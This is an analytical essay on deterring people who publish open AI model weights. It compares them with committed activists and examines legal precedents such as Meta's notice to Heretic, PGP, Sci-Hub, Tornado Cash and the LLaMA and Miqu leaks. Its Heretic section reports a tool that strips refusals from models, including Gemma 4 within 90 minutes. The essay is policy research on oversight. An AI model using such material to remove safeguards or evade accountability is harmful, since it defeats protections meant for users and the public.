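Without offers of money to restrict releases, we can't observe whether releasers would find them insulting. Releasers have often been angry about restrictions, but this is weaker evidence that openness is sacred to them. A driver may be furious when the council takes away her parking space, even if she would have sold it for the right sum. The stronger evidence in the experiments was that absolutists reacted worse to a concession with money attached than to the same concession without it.

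Some of the anger also rests on practical claims, such as EleutherAI's complaint that the restrictions placed almost no burden on large companies and achieved little, or the prediction on r/LocalLLaMA that takedowns would push people towards unsafe files. Evidence that a restriction worked could answer either claim, though it might not satisfy everyone who makes it.

Even so, the anger could matter later, because Palestinian teenagers' sacred values seemed to come partly from a sense that their group was in danger. If releasers come to see every rule as an attack on people like them, openness could become sacred to some who now prefer it.

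### Caring how much harm is at stake

EleutherAI wrote that the decision to release is "always a tradeoff", called its planned model "net good for society", and named a size of model it would not publish. It was weighing benefits against harms, not following an absolute rule. Neither is Hartford, who accepts some refusals in a popular chatbot.

A clearer case comes from outside AI. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written several open-source tools that worked with the company's software. According to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, he learned during a campaign against companies that worked with US immigration authorities that the authorities were using his code. He immediately removed it from GitHub and a second distribution site. He had accepted that strangers could use his work, but he objected to this use strongly enough to withdraw it.

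The article also describes open-source "purists" who think software is neutral. They call it a tool whose good uses outweigh its bad ones, so they would have to change their conclusion if they came to believe it did more harm than good. The leader of the deepfake project who ignored evidence of pornography in his crash reports comes closer to real indifference to harm.

It is harder to tell whether openness is a sacred value for members of r/LocalLLaMA, who expected bad actors to exist with or without open models. Someone who thinks a release adds no harm looks the same from outside as someone who doesn't care about harm. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask whether they would release a model they believed would get people killed.

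Most of the public evidence therefore suggests that releasers strongly prefer openness, within limits. But it comes mainly from people who explain themselves in public, and an absolutist who uploads anonymously may never give reasons. Even a small minority of absolutists would matter. In the larger Iranian survey, 14% of respondents held nuclear energy sacred. If the same share of 200 potential releasers held openness sacred, 28 of them would be absolutists.

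### A study that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment that puts these tests to AI developers or open-source contributors. The closest work is on their beliefs and motives. Ghosh's *Understanding Free Software Developers* describes a survey of more than 2,700 people about their ethical, political and economic motives. *Towards An Empirical Theory of Ideologies* (2023) draws on 22 interviews and 41 recordings of speeches by board members of the Open Source Initiative. It sorts the movement's ideology into six parts, including goals, norms and relations with other groups. Neither study offered people a reward for giving up a belief or threatened them for keeping it.

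Such a study could recruit people who have published altered models on Hugging Face, along with ordinary open-source programmers for comparison. Researchers would first ask participants whether they would give up publishing strong models if the benefits were great enough, or would never give it up. Each participant would then judge one of four versions of an agreement, assigned at random.

| Version | What participants would read |
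|---|---|
| Plain request | Developers everywhere stop publishing models above a stated level of ability |
| Money | The same agreement, with a yearly payment to each developer who complies |
| Threat | The same agreement, with a large fine for anyone who breaks it |
| Symbolic concession | The same agreement, with a declaration by governments and AI companies that the public has a right to understand AI |

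The researchers would vary the size of the payment and the fine. They would also vary how many deaths a release might cause and how likely those deaths are, since people with an absolute rule should hardly react to either.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions, the study would need about 64 absolutists per version, or 256 across all four. That would mean recruiting about 1,800 releasers if one in seven is an absolutist, the share in the larger Iranian survey, or about 500 if half are.

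A study of releasers would need real stakes as well as hypothetical questions. Berns and colleagues explained their real-money auction only just before it began, so that participants couldn't plan their earlier answers around it. A similar auction could pay releasers to postpone a harmless upload by a month. Researchers can't ethically threaten participants with prosecution, so they would have to wait for a real law or takedown and see whether participants' uploads changed.

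Openness would count as a sacred value for people who refused every price and reacted worse to an offer of money than to the same request without one, especially if larger sums made them angrier. People who named a price, or whose answers changed with the number of deaths, would have a strong preference rather than a sacred value. The most secretive releasers would probably not take part, and others might exaggerate their resistance if they expected governments to read the results.

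### What a committed person can still lose

If the study found some absolutists, it might seem that no threat could stop them, since someone who would refuse any sum of money might also accept any fine. Many analysts reasoned this way about terrorists after 2001, arguing that they were irrational, were too committed to fear punishment, and gave states no clear target for retaliation.

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, disagree. Releasing an AI model is nothing like terrorism, and the comparison here is only about how to deter people who care deeply about a cause. Trager and Zagorcheva measure commitment by how much people value their political goals compared with life, liberty, property and social standing. Threats to the life or property of highly committed people may fail. But because these people value their goals so much, they have a great deal to lose if a state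 threatens the goals themselves.

A threat of punishment works only if it comes with an offer, stated or implied, to leave people alone if they hold back. There must therefore be some outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. If their aims are exactly opposed, no such outcome exists and deterrence by punishment fails. Trager and Zagorcheva think few groups have aims this opposed to their adversaries', mainly parts of al-Qaida.

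Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group that wanted more autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The group kept fighting after the army overran its main base in 2000, so force alone had not deterred it. It had also let foreign militants train in its camps. After September 2001, the United States threatened to list it as a terrorist organisation, which would have made it harder to raise money abroad. American officials later warned that its region could lose $30 million in aid if it kept its links with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant group. In November 2002 the group promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, and it later supplied intelligence against another militant group, Abu Sayyaf.

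The Philippine and American armies attacked Abu Sayyaf directly in 2002. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island.

### Objections from the evidence on terrorism

The Philippine case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The front had never shared al-Qaida's global aims, and it had condemned the September 11 attacks, so the United States was asking it to give up something it valued less than autonomy. Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about whether the threats also helped the peace talks, which had begun years earlier. The case shows that a committed group may give up a side activity to protect its main goal, but not that it would give up the goal itself.

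Evidence on deterrence from other fields is mixed. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines how the risk of new republican attacks changed after six British measures. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three measures seem to have raised the risk, two had no apparent effect and one lowered it. The one that lowered it was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, which offers little guidance for deterring people who release AI models.

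A study of 28 European countries by Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues found that arrests and convictions deterred terrorism while longer sentences did not, which would fit what criminologists have found about ordinary crime. But *WEA23 Replication*, a re-analysis of the study's data, estimates that the researchers had 57% fewer observations than they claimed. After accounting for the missing data, it found no statistically significant effects. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) adds that findings from one place may not hold in another.

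Some people also stay committed after they are punished. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on people who will sacrifice themselves for a cause, describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons. After several years inside, jihadist prisoners felt as closely bound to their group and its values as before, while members of violent gangs felt less bound to theirs. The study doesn't show whether the threat of prison would have stopped anyone beforehand. If releasers are more like the jihadists in this respect, a prison sentence is unlikely to change their minds.

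### A programmer with a job and a project

A hypothetical programmer maintains a popular tool for running models at home, works at a software company and publishes under her own name. She would refuse any payment to withhold a model. A fine might not deter her either, but losing her job, the respect of other programmers or the chance to keep working on her tool might.

If publishing a model above the legal limit could get a releaser banned from the project, she has to weigh that release against all the open work she could still do. If she values that work three times as much as the release, the threat deters her when she thinks the chance of a ban is above one in three. She would be giving up some openness to keep more of it, rather than trading it for money, so in Tetlock's terms the trade-off would be tragic rather than taboo.

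A threat to the project is weaker in one way than a threat to a rebel group's territory, because if the tool's code is public, other people can copy it and carry on. She would lose her own part in the project but might not think the cause had lost much. The threat also raises a problem of fairness, since shutting down a lawful tool because its maintainer published something else would punish everyone who uses it as well as her. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* discusses the legal and moral difficulty for a democracy of threatening what its opponents hold dear.

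She also has to believe that the government will leave her alone if she complies. Members of r/LocalLLaMA who think safety laws are a way to concentrate control would expect a stricter limit to follow. A fixed limit that also applied to companies and governments would be easier to trust. If the law banned all open-weight models instead, she would have no lawful work left to protect, and hobbyists might side with the absolutists. Something similar happened in the Philippines, where the communist New People's Army announced that it would join forces with the Moro front, apparently because Western governments had frozen its foreign assets.

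Sin (2024) argues in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that a state has to decide exactly what it wants to deter. Asking the programmer to withhold one dangerous model is a much smaller demand than asking her to stop releasing models, and she can agree to it without abandoning her principles.

Trager and Zagorcheva also recommend threatening people early, while they are still unsure of success. Suppose a replicator values a finished model at $200,000. If the project has a 10% chance of success at the start, its expected value is $20,000, and an expected penalty above that should deter the replicator. Once the model is ready to upload and success is almost certain, the expected penalty would have to be close to $200,000. An early threat could also discourage a company from donating chips, since it probably cares less about the release than the volunteers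 do. Someone who alters an existing model can finish in days, which leaves much less time to make a threat.

The argument is weakest for someone who has no project to lose, or who cares more about one model than about everything they could release later. In a footnote, Trager and Zagorcheva say that deterring individuals weakens a group only when few others are willing to take their place. A person who already has the weights can upload them alone, so a government that deters the programmer with the popular tool still has to worry about an anonymous stranger with the same file.

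## What legal threats have done to committed releasers

There seems to be no public record of a government prosecuting anyone for publishing an AI model on principle. The nearest evidence comes from companies' notices to people who altered or copied their models, and from older cases in which programmers published something a government or an industry wanted to suppress.

### What a private releaser can be threatened with

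In the United States, the quickest threat is a copyright notice. A website that promptly removes material after a complaint keeps its protection from lawsuits over what its users upload, so most sites remove the material first and let the uploader object afterwards. The site can then restore it unless the company sues within about two weeks. Meta (2023) used this procedure against llama-dl, a GitHub page connected with the leak of its LLaMA model. After reviewing a sample of other users' copies of the page, Meta's representative said that all or most of the copies infringed too. The notice also asked GitHub to act against the account holder.

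Nobody knows whether such a claim would succeed at trial. American copyright protects only the work of human authors, and a computer sets a model's weights by arithmetic, so a court might decide that weights have no copyright. A hobbyist would have to pay lawyers to find out, and would risk damages of up to $150,000 per work if the court found the infringement deliberate.

A company can also claim that a modifier broke its licence. Under Meta's Llama terms, people own the changes they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original, and may use the Llama name only as the licence requires. The Llama 4 terms, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, forbid users to hide a system's known dangers or to connect the model to tools designed to generate unlawful content. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Meta grants people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the Llama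 4 models that handle images as well as text, so a programmer in Berlin who alters one never had permission to use it.

Developers can only enforce terms they chose to write. Meta released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 lets anyone alter and redistribute the model for any purpose, so Meta would have little basis in the licence to object to an uncensored version.

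Export rules matter less than their reputation suggests, since American controls generally exclude technology that is already public. In January 2025 the US government announced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but these covered only closed models, and in May the Commerce Department said it would not enforce them. People who leak closed models face the heaviest legal threat, up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret.

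The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open licence is exempt from most of the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

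Most committed releasers work far below these levels. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 7 × 10²². Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22 days on a thousand specialised chips. A single home graphics processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 600 years. Removing a model's refusals can take only minutes, so the Act's rules on general-purpose models hardly apply to people who do this.

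### Meta's notice to Heretic

The clearest test of a legal threat against a modifier came in May 2026, when a company acting for Meta emailed a notice to the project behind Heretic, Weidmann's program for removing refusals. Weidmann said that month that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

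Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that Heretic announced it was "recanting" its altered versions of Llama and removed them from every repository it controlled. Heretic kept its software, and its altered versions of other companies' models stayed up.

The announcement was sarcastic throughout. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that it praised Llama as one of the 200 best model families, behind only 168 models from 23 competitors. It mentioned the lawsuits Meta itself faced over how it had made Llama, and promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

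The project also opened an official copy of its code on Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany, and planned more copies. It said it was developing technical measures so that access to its models would not depend on any single provider, and a later version of the software went further towards that goal. AI-Radar's *Heretic Grimoire* reports that by then a contributor had preserved ten altered models so that people could recreate them, and that the models later disappeared from Hugging Face.

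Meta got what it asked for, but the project gave up little. By the project's mocking account, Llama was no longer worth much, and a user who wanted an uncensored model could choose one built on a stronger base model. The Philippine rebels described by Trager and Zagorcheva made a similar bargain when they gave up a side activity to protect their main goal.

Weidmann was also hard to sue at home. He was a German who had lived in Bhopal, India, since 2015, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, so Meta would have had to go to an Indian court. But his project kept its models on American websites that respond to American legal notices, which gave Meta a simpler way to put pressure on him. The Codeberg copy made the software less dependent on those websites.

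It is harder to say how much of the hardening Meta caused, because Weidmann was also preparing for takedowns by the hosting sites and might have set up the extra copies anyway. In September 2026 Heretic's website still offered the software and linked to its GitHub and Hugging Face pages, and a new version came out in early November. Weidmann's later count of downloads from Hugging Face alone was more than 100 million. Both counts are his own, and much of the growth probably came from better models becoming available to alter.

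Weidmann died in November 2026, shortly after archiving the project and leaving its development to the open-source community. There is no confirmed link between his death and his work, and no evidence that he archived the project because of Meta's notice. The software is still available on GitHub and Codeberg, according to HeadTopics' *Investigan muerte de creador alemán de Heretic en Bhopal, India*.

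### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Weidmann faced a company's letter, while Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, faced a criminal investigation for publishing PGP, a program that encrypts email. A US Senate bill of January 1991 called on communications companies to make sure that the government could read their customers' messages. Zimmermann later wrote that the bill had led him to publish PGP free of charge that year. PGP was out by June, and Congress never passed the provision. The threat of a ban had brought the release forward, as some members of r/LocalLLaMA would expect.

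RSA Data Security, which controlled the patent on a method PGP used, objected first, and Zimmermann agreed to stop distributing the program himself. Volunteers in New Zealand and Europe then finished the next version with his advice and published it in 1992.

American export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, and people abroad had downloaded PGP from the internet, so in 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the rules. The investigation lasted about three years. During that time, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed a new version to Americans, and its publishing house printed the program's code as a book because the export rules did not cover books. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann. He started a company to sell PGP, and in 2000 the government relaxed the rules.

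The patent dispute ended more quietly. MIT's version of PGP used code that RSA offered free for non-commercial use, so Zimmermann's supporters could carry on lawfully. Neither threat stopped PGP from spreading, but Zimmermann changed his behaviour more for RSA, which had a narrow complaint and an acceptable way to settle it, than for the government.

### Alexandra Elbakyan and Sci-Hub

Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan who thinks science should belong to everybody, started Sci-Hub in 2011 to give free access to scientific papers, including those that publishers sell. In 2017 a New York court ordered her to pay the publisher Elsevier $15 million, and a Virginia court awarded the American Chemical Society another $4.8 million. She lives outside the United States. She did not contest either case to the end, and she did not pay.

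In the release condition, C was $19.8 million but p was close to zero. If Elbakyan put the chance of having to pay at one in a thousand, the expected cost was $19,800 for a site with tens of millions of papers. The judgments made it harder for her to travel, and the publishers used court orders to take away Sci-Hub's web addresses, but she moved the site to new ones.

An Indian lawsuit had more effect. In December 2020 Elsevier and two other publishers sued Sci-Hub in Delhi, and Elbakyan's lawyers promised the court that the site would add no new papers during the case. She kept the promise for months, apparently because she thought she could win. Indian copyright law has a broad exception for education, and a victory would have made the site lawful in a country with many researchers. In September 2021 she said the order had expired and added more than two million papers. The court disagreed,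 and in August 2025 it ordered internet providers in India to block the site.

Elbakyan had ignored nearly $20 million in damages, but she complied for a while with a court that could give her something she wanted. She also cared about her reputation. In 2017 she blocked Sci-Hub's users in Russia for several days after a quarrel with Russian scientists. The quarrel peaked when an entomologist named a parasitic wasp after her, which she took as an insult, though he said he had meant it as a compliment.

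### Tornado Cash

Prison is a more serious threat than a debt that can't be collected. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell who withdrew which deposit. Its founders, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, presented it as a tool for financial privacy, but they also held tokens whose value rose with the project's success, so they were not acting purely on principle.

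In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers and other criminals had laundered money through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days later, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025.

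A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge the next month to overturn the conviction. American prosecutors had also charged Semenov, but he was still at large when Storm's trial began.

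None of this stopped the program, because in 2020 the founders had given up the power to change it, and it runs on thousands of computers they do not control. Its use fell sharply after the sanctions, when cryptocurrency companies began to refuse money that had passed through it. But in March 2024 the analysis firm Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had gone back to it. After GitHub removed the project's code, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, republished it so that his students could study it. An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction code that nobody owned, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

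This is the closest of these precedents to a published model, because arresting the author did not take the program away from anyone. The arrest may still have deterred others from writing such programs, which would be hard to observe, but the government sent them a mixed message. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime.

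### The Yuzu emulator

Yuzu was a free program for playing Nintendo Switch games on an ordinary computer. Nintendo sued its developer, the small American company Tropic Haze, on 26 February 2024. Nintendo argued that Yuzu broke the encryption on Switch games, and that pirates had downloaded a new Zelda game more than a million times before it went on sale. Seven days later Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut down Yuzu, along with an emulator for an older Nintendo console.

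Yuzu's developers were enthusiasts, but they were not releasing on principle alone, since supporters were paying them about $30,000 a month, according to Nintendo. They also had a registered company, an income and real names that a court could find, while Elbakyan had none of these within reach of an American court.

Other programmers had copied the code and soon published successors under new names. Nintendo pursued these too. The hosting site GitLab removed one of the best known, Suyu, which moved to its own server, and GitHub took down 8,535 copies of Yuzu after a single notice. That October another Switch emulator, Ryujinx, closed after Nintendo contacted its lead developer and offered him an agreement.

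An emulator needs skilled programmers to fix its faults and adapt it to new games, so copies fall behind if its authors stop work and nobody capable replaces them. A published language model will do the same things in five years that it does today. Legal threats should therefore achieve more against tools such as Heretic, which programmers have to update for each new family of models, than against the altered models people have already made with them.

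### Stopping, partial compliance, displacement and hardening

The five cases produced four kinds of response, and most produced more than one. Some people stopped, and some gave up the disputed part and kept the rest. Sometimes the work passed to someone else (displacement), and sometimes the releaser or their supporters made the project harder to suppress (hardening).

| Case | Threat or penalty | What the releaser did | Outcome |
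|---|---|---|---|
| Heretic | Legal notice from Meta | Removed altered Llama models, kept the software | Partial compliance and hardening |
| PGP | Patent complaint, then a criminal investigation without charges | Stopped distributing it personally, kept supporting the project | Partial compliance, displacement and hardening |
| Sci-Hub | $19.8 million in damages, lost web addresses, an Indian lawsuit | Ignored the damages, paused new papers for the Indian court | Hardening, with temporary partial compliance |
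| Tornado Cash | Sanctions and criminal convictions | Could no longer stop the program | Use fell, then partly recovered; displacement of the code |
| Yuzu | Lawsuit and $2.4 million settlement | Closed within a week | Stopping and displacement |

Only Yuzu's developers stopped completely. They had the most to lose and the least at stake in principle, so their case does not show which of these led them to stop. The releasers in Heretic's case and Zimmermann's patent dispute complied with a narrow demand because it left them free to continue. Elbakyan paused when a court could have ruled her work lawful, and resumed when she thought her promise to pause no longer bound her.

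Releasers in these cases took practical steps to make their work harder to suppress. Heretic added a second host, MIT printed a book, and Sci-Hub changed addresses. The backfire effect would predict that the threats made people value openness more, but these steps don't show that, because releasers whose convictions hadn't changed would also have reason to take them.

None of these threats concerned a dangerous AI model. Nintendo was protecting its sales, Meta was protecting its licence, and the Treasury was targeting money laundering. A releaser who dismisses a publisher's demand might take a law more seriously if many countries had passed it to prevent a catastrophe, or might see it as the same kind of control on a larger scale.

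### The people nobody writes about

Famous cases are a biased sample of responses to legal threats. A programmer who deletes a file and goes back to work rarely makes the news, while one who fights for years attracts journalists, lawyers and donations. Suppose 100 people receive a threat and 90 comply. If the press covers half of the ten who defy it and one in thirty of those who comply, the public hears of five defiant people and three compliant ones, so defiance looks like the usual response.

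Some owners of the 8,535 copies of Yuzu may have put their copies somewhere else, but hardly any became known for doing so. The same is true of the people whose copies of llama-dl Meta listed in its notice.

Legal threats have also led to quiet compliance over AI training data. EleutherAI's Pile included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books, many of them pirated. In 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance got a website called The Eye to remove its copy. EleutherAI's next large collection, the Common Pile, contains only openly licensed text. EleutherAI also had scientific reasons for this change, so the takedown notice may have had little to do with it, but changes like this attract far less attention than court battles.

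The cases understate the effect of threats because they leave out people who never started for fear of a lawsuit. This bias matters most when estimating how the typical releaser responds, and less when judging a limit that a single release can break. The cases also leave out people who published under false names and whom nobody managed to threaten.

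## Anonymous releasers and the odds of being caught

The chance of a penalty, p in the release condition, depends on identifying the releaser, bringing them before a willing court and winning the case. Identification comes first because nobody can fine, sue or jail an unknown releaser.

The table multiplies the chances of these three steps for three people who each face a $50,000 fine. The percentages are invented for illustration.

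| Releaser | Identified | Within reach | Case succeeds | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a real name | 100% | 50% | 60% | 30% | $15,000 |
| Uses one false name for years | 30% | 50% | 60% | 9% | $4,500 |
| Uploads once, under no lasting name | 2% | 50% | 60% | 0.6% | $300 |

A treaty that brought everyone within a court's reach would double all three chances, but the third person's would still be only 1.2%. Raising that person's chance of being identified from 2% to 20% would multiply the expected penalty by ten. For anonymous releasers, then, most of the possible gain would come from identifying them more often.

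### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that Meta would decide on applications case by case. The files were worth having because LLaMA had beaten GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in its tests.

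About a week later, someone using the name "llamanon" posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models on 4chan's technology board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone also proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent link.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, quoted by Boughedda, it said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It also sent removal requests to sites where users had posted copies. One notice, quoted by Vice, called a copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, and the copy named in the notice went offline. The torrent had no such host for Meta to contact. The weights may also have spread by another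 route, since a programmer known as shawwn told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook itself and not from 4chan.

Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also questioned Meta. On 6 June, in a letter now on a U.S. Senate website, they asked its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal. The senators called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", as quoted in ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

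Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Experts told the site that the letter threatened open-source AI, which suggests that a leak can bring pressure on people who had nothing to do with it. Meta did not change direction under the pressure. By mid-June it was reportedly preparing a version for commercial use, and in July it published the weights of Llama 2.

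According to VentureBeat, the LLaMA leak gave programmers everywhere their first full access to a model comparable to GPT. WizardLM, the model that Hartford uncensored, was a modified version of LLaMA, and the forum r/LocalLLaMA was named after LLaMA. The university researchers who made Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, to respect the licence. Users needed Meta's original files to run Vicuna, and the leak had made those files available to people without permission.

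Futurism thought the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access. The leaker's name seems never to have become public. Meta had a list of approved applicants, but if they all received identical files, Meta could not have told from the leaked copy which of them had passed it on.

### Miqu

Mistral, a French AI company, had more success tracing a leak in January 2024. A user called miqudev uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, and an anonymous person posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. In most early tests it equalled or beat Mistral's best public model. People wondered whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose until Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as VentureBeat reported.

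Mensch said the leaked file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start work with a few customers. He didn't explain how the company had traced it. A watermark can identify the source of a leak if each customer's copy carries a different mark. Even without a watermark, Mistral would have had far fewer customers to suspect than Meta had applicants.

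Mensch did not publicly name the employee or the customer, and there seems to be no public record of a lawsuit. On the model's Hugging Face page, he appears to have suggested only that the uploader "might consider attribution" by crediting Mistral. Users replied with jokes, one asking for the employee's name so that they could give proper credit. In another discussion on the site, about the ethics of hosting a leaked model, one user asked Hugging Face to check with Mistral before removing anything, because Mistral "seems to not care".

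So identifying the leaker is not enough if nobody wants to act on it. The model was old, the publicity was flattering, and suing a customer's employee would have been awkward. A government enforcing an agreement on dangerous models would have a stronger reason to act. Marked copies could help it find leakers at companies and their customers, but not replicators, who never had a marked copy, or modifiers, who start from weights that are already public.

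Some disclosures are accidents, so threats cannot deter them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that an accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model. An outsider gains far less from learning that a model exists than from getting its weights. But an accidental leak of the weights would be as permanent as a deliberate one, and only better security could prevent it.

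### What a false name is worth

Someone who publishes under a real name, as Hartford and Weidmann did, can lose a job, money or freedom. The public can take nothing from someone like llamanon, who uses a name once. A host can delete the file, and friends who know the secret might object, but the leaker can be punished only if investigators find them. The leaker also gives up nearly all the credit, so people who release models mainly for admiration have little reason to choose full anonymity.

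Many people who alter models use a stable pseudonym, which falls between full anonymity and a legal name. Followers learn to trust the pseudonym, and downloads build up under it. A host can suspend the account, and other developers can stop recommending its models or working with its owner. These measures can work without anyone knowing the owner's legal identity, but only if the owner would mind starting again under a new name.

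Drug dealers on anonymous websites face the same choice, because customers rely on a dealer's past reviews. In the summer of 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest of these markets, and many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa. Dutch police had secretly taken over Hansa and ran it for 27 days, reading private messages, before they closed it and announced what they had done. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied the 220 dealers who joined a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. The researchers used a search engine that matched usernames and PGP keys, the codes that let customers check that they are dealing with the same person as before.

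Of the 220 newcomers, 131 could be traced to an earlier market. Two-thirds of those had changed neither their name nor their key, even though the police had just shown what they could do. The other 40% of the newcomers could not be traced. Some were probably new to the business, while others had given up months or years of reputation to be safe, but the data don't show which were which. Hardly any newcomers came from Hansa alone, which may mean that its dealers were the most frightened.

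People who publish models gain admiration rather than sales, so many would probably be just as reluctant to give up a known name. Keeping a name for a long time also gives investigators more evidence. Some dealers who tried to start afresh registered their new key with their old email address. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who ran an illegal website behind Cloudflare, a protection service. Police arrested him in 2018 after linking his Cloudflare account to his Google account. A person who uploads one file has far fewer chances to make such a mistake.

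### Arrests, takedowns and adverts

The man was selling denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have tried several ways of stopping this trade, and the attacks are easy to count, so researchers can compare the methods, as they can for few other anonymous activities.

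*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) drew on five years of records from decoy machines that booters had unknowingly used in their attacks, along with the attack totals that booters advertised. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the trend and the season, and found five periods when the real number fell well below the estimate.

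| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of Mirai, an attack program, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
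| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Several other court sentences had no visible effect, and other events may explain part of the fall after the Mirai case. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, that closing one booter helps briefly, and that the effect of acting against many at once lasts longest. The longest fall came after an FBI agent phoned the owner of HackForums, who then banned booter adverts, and it did not require the police to identify any sellers.

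The effect also varied by country. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, where, the researchers note, people have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation. The arrests seem to have provoked real attacks, whereas people in the experiments on sacred values only said they were angrier. However, the attackers were hardly defending a sacred value.

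The cheapest measure was advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising, but they stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts changed how people judged the risk of arrest. They think the adverts kept newcomers out by correcting a belief, common among booter users, that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal.

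A much larger operation followed in December 2022, when the FBI seized the addresses of the 48 largest booters and the NCA set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found that attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for at most about six weeks. About half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, though with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, every site returned and attacks hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. That matches the earlier example, in which a threat stops 190 of 200 possible releasers but not the ten who matter.

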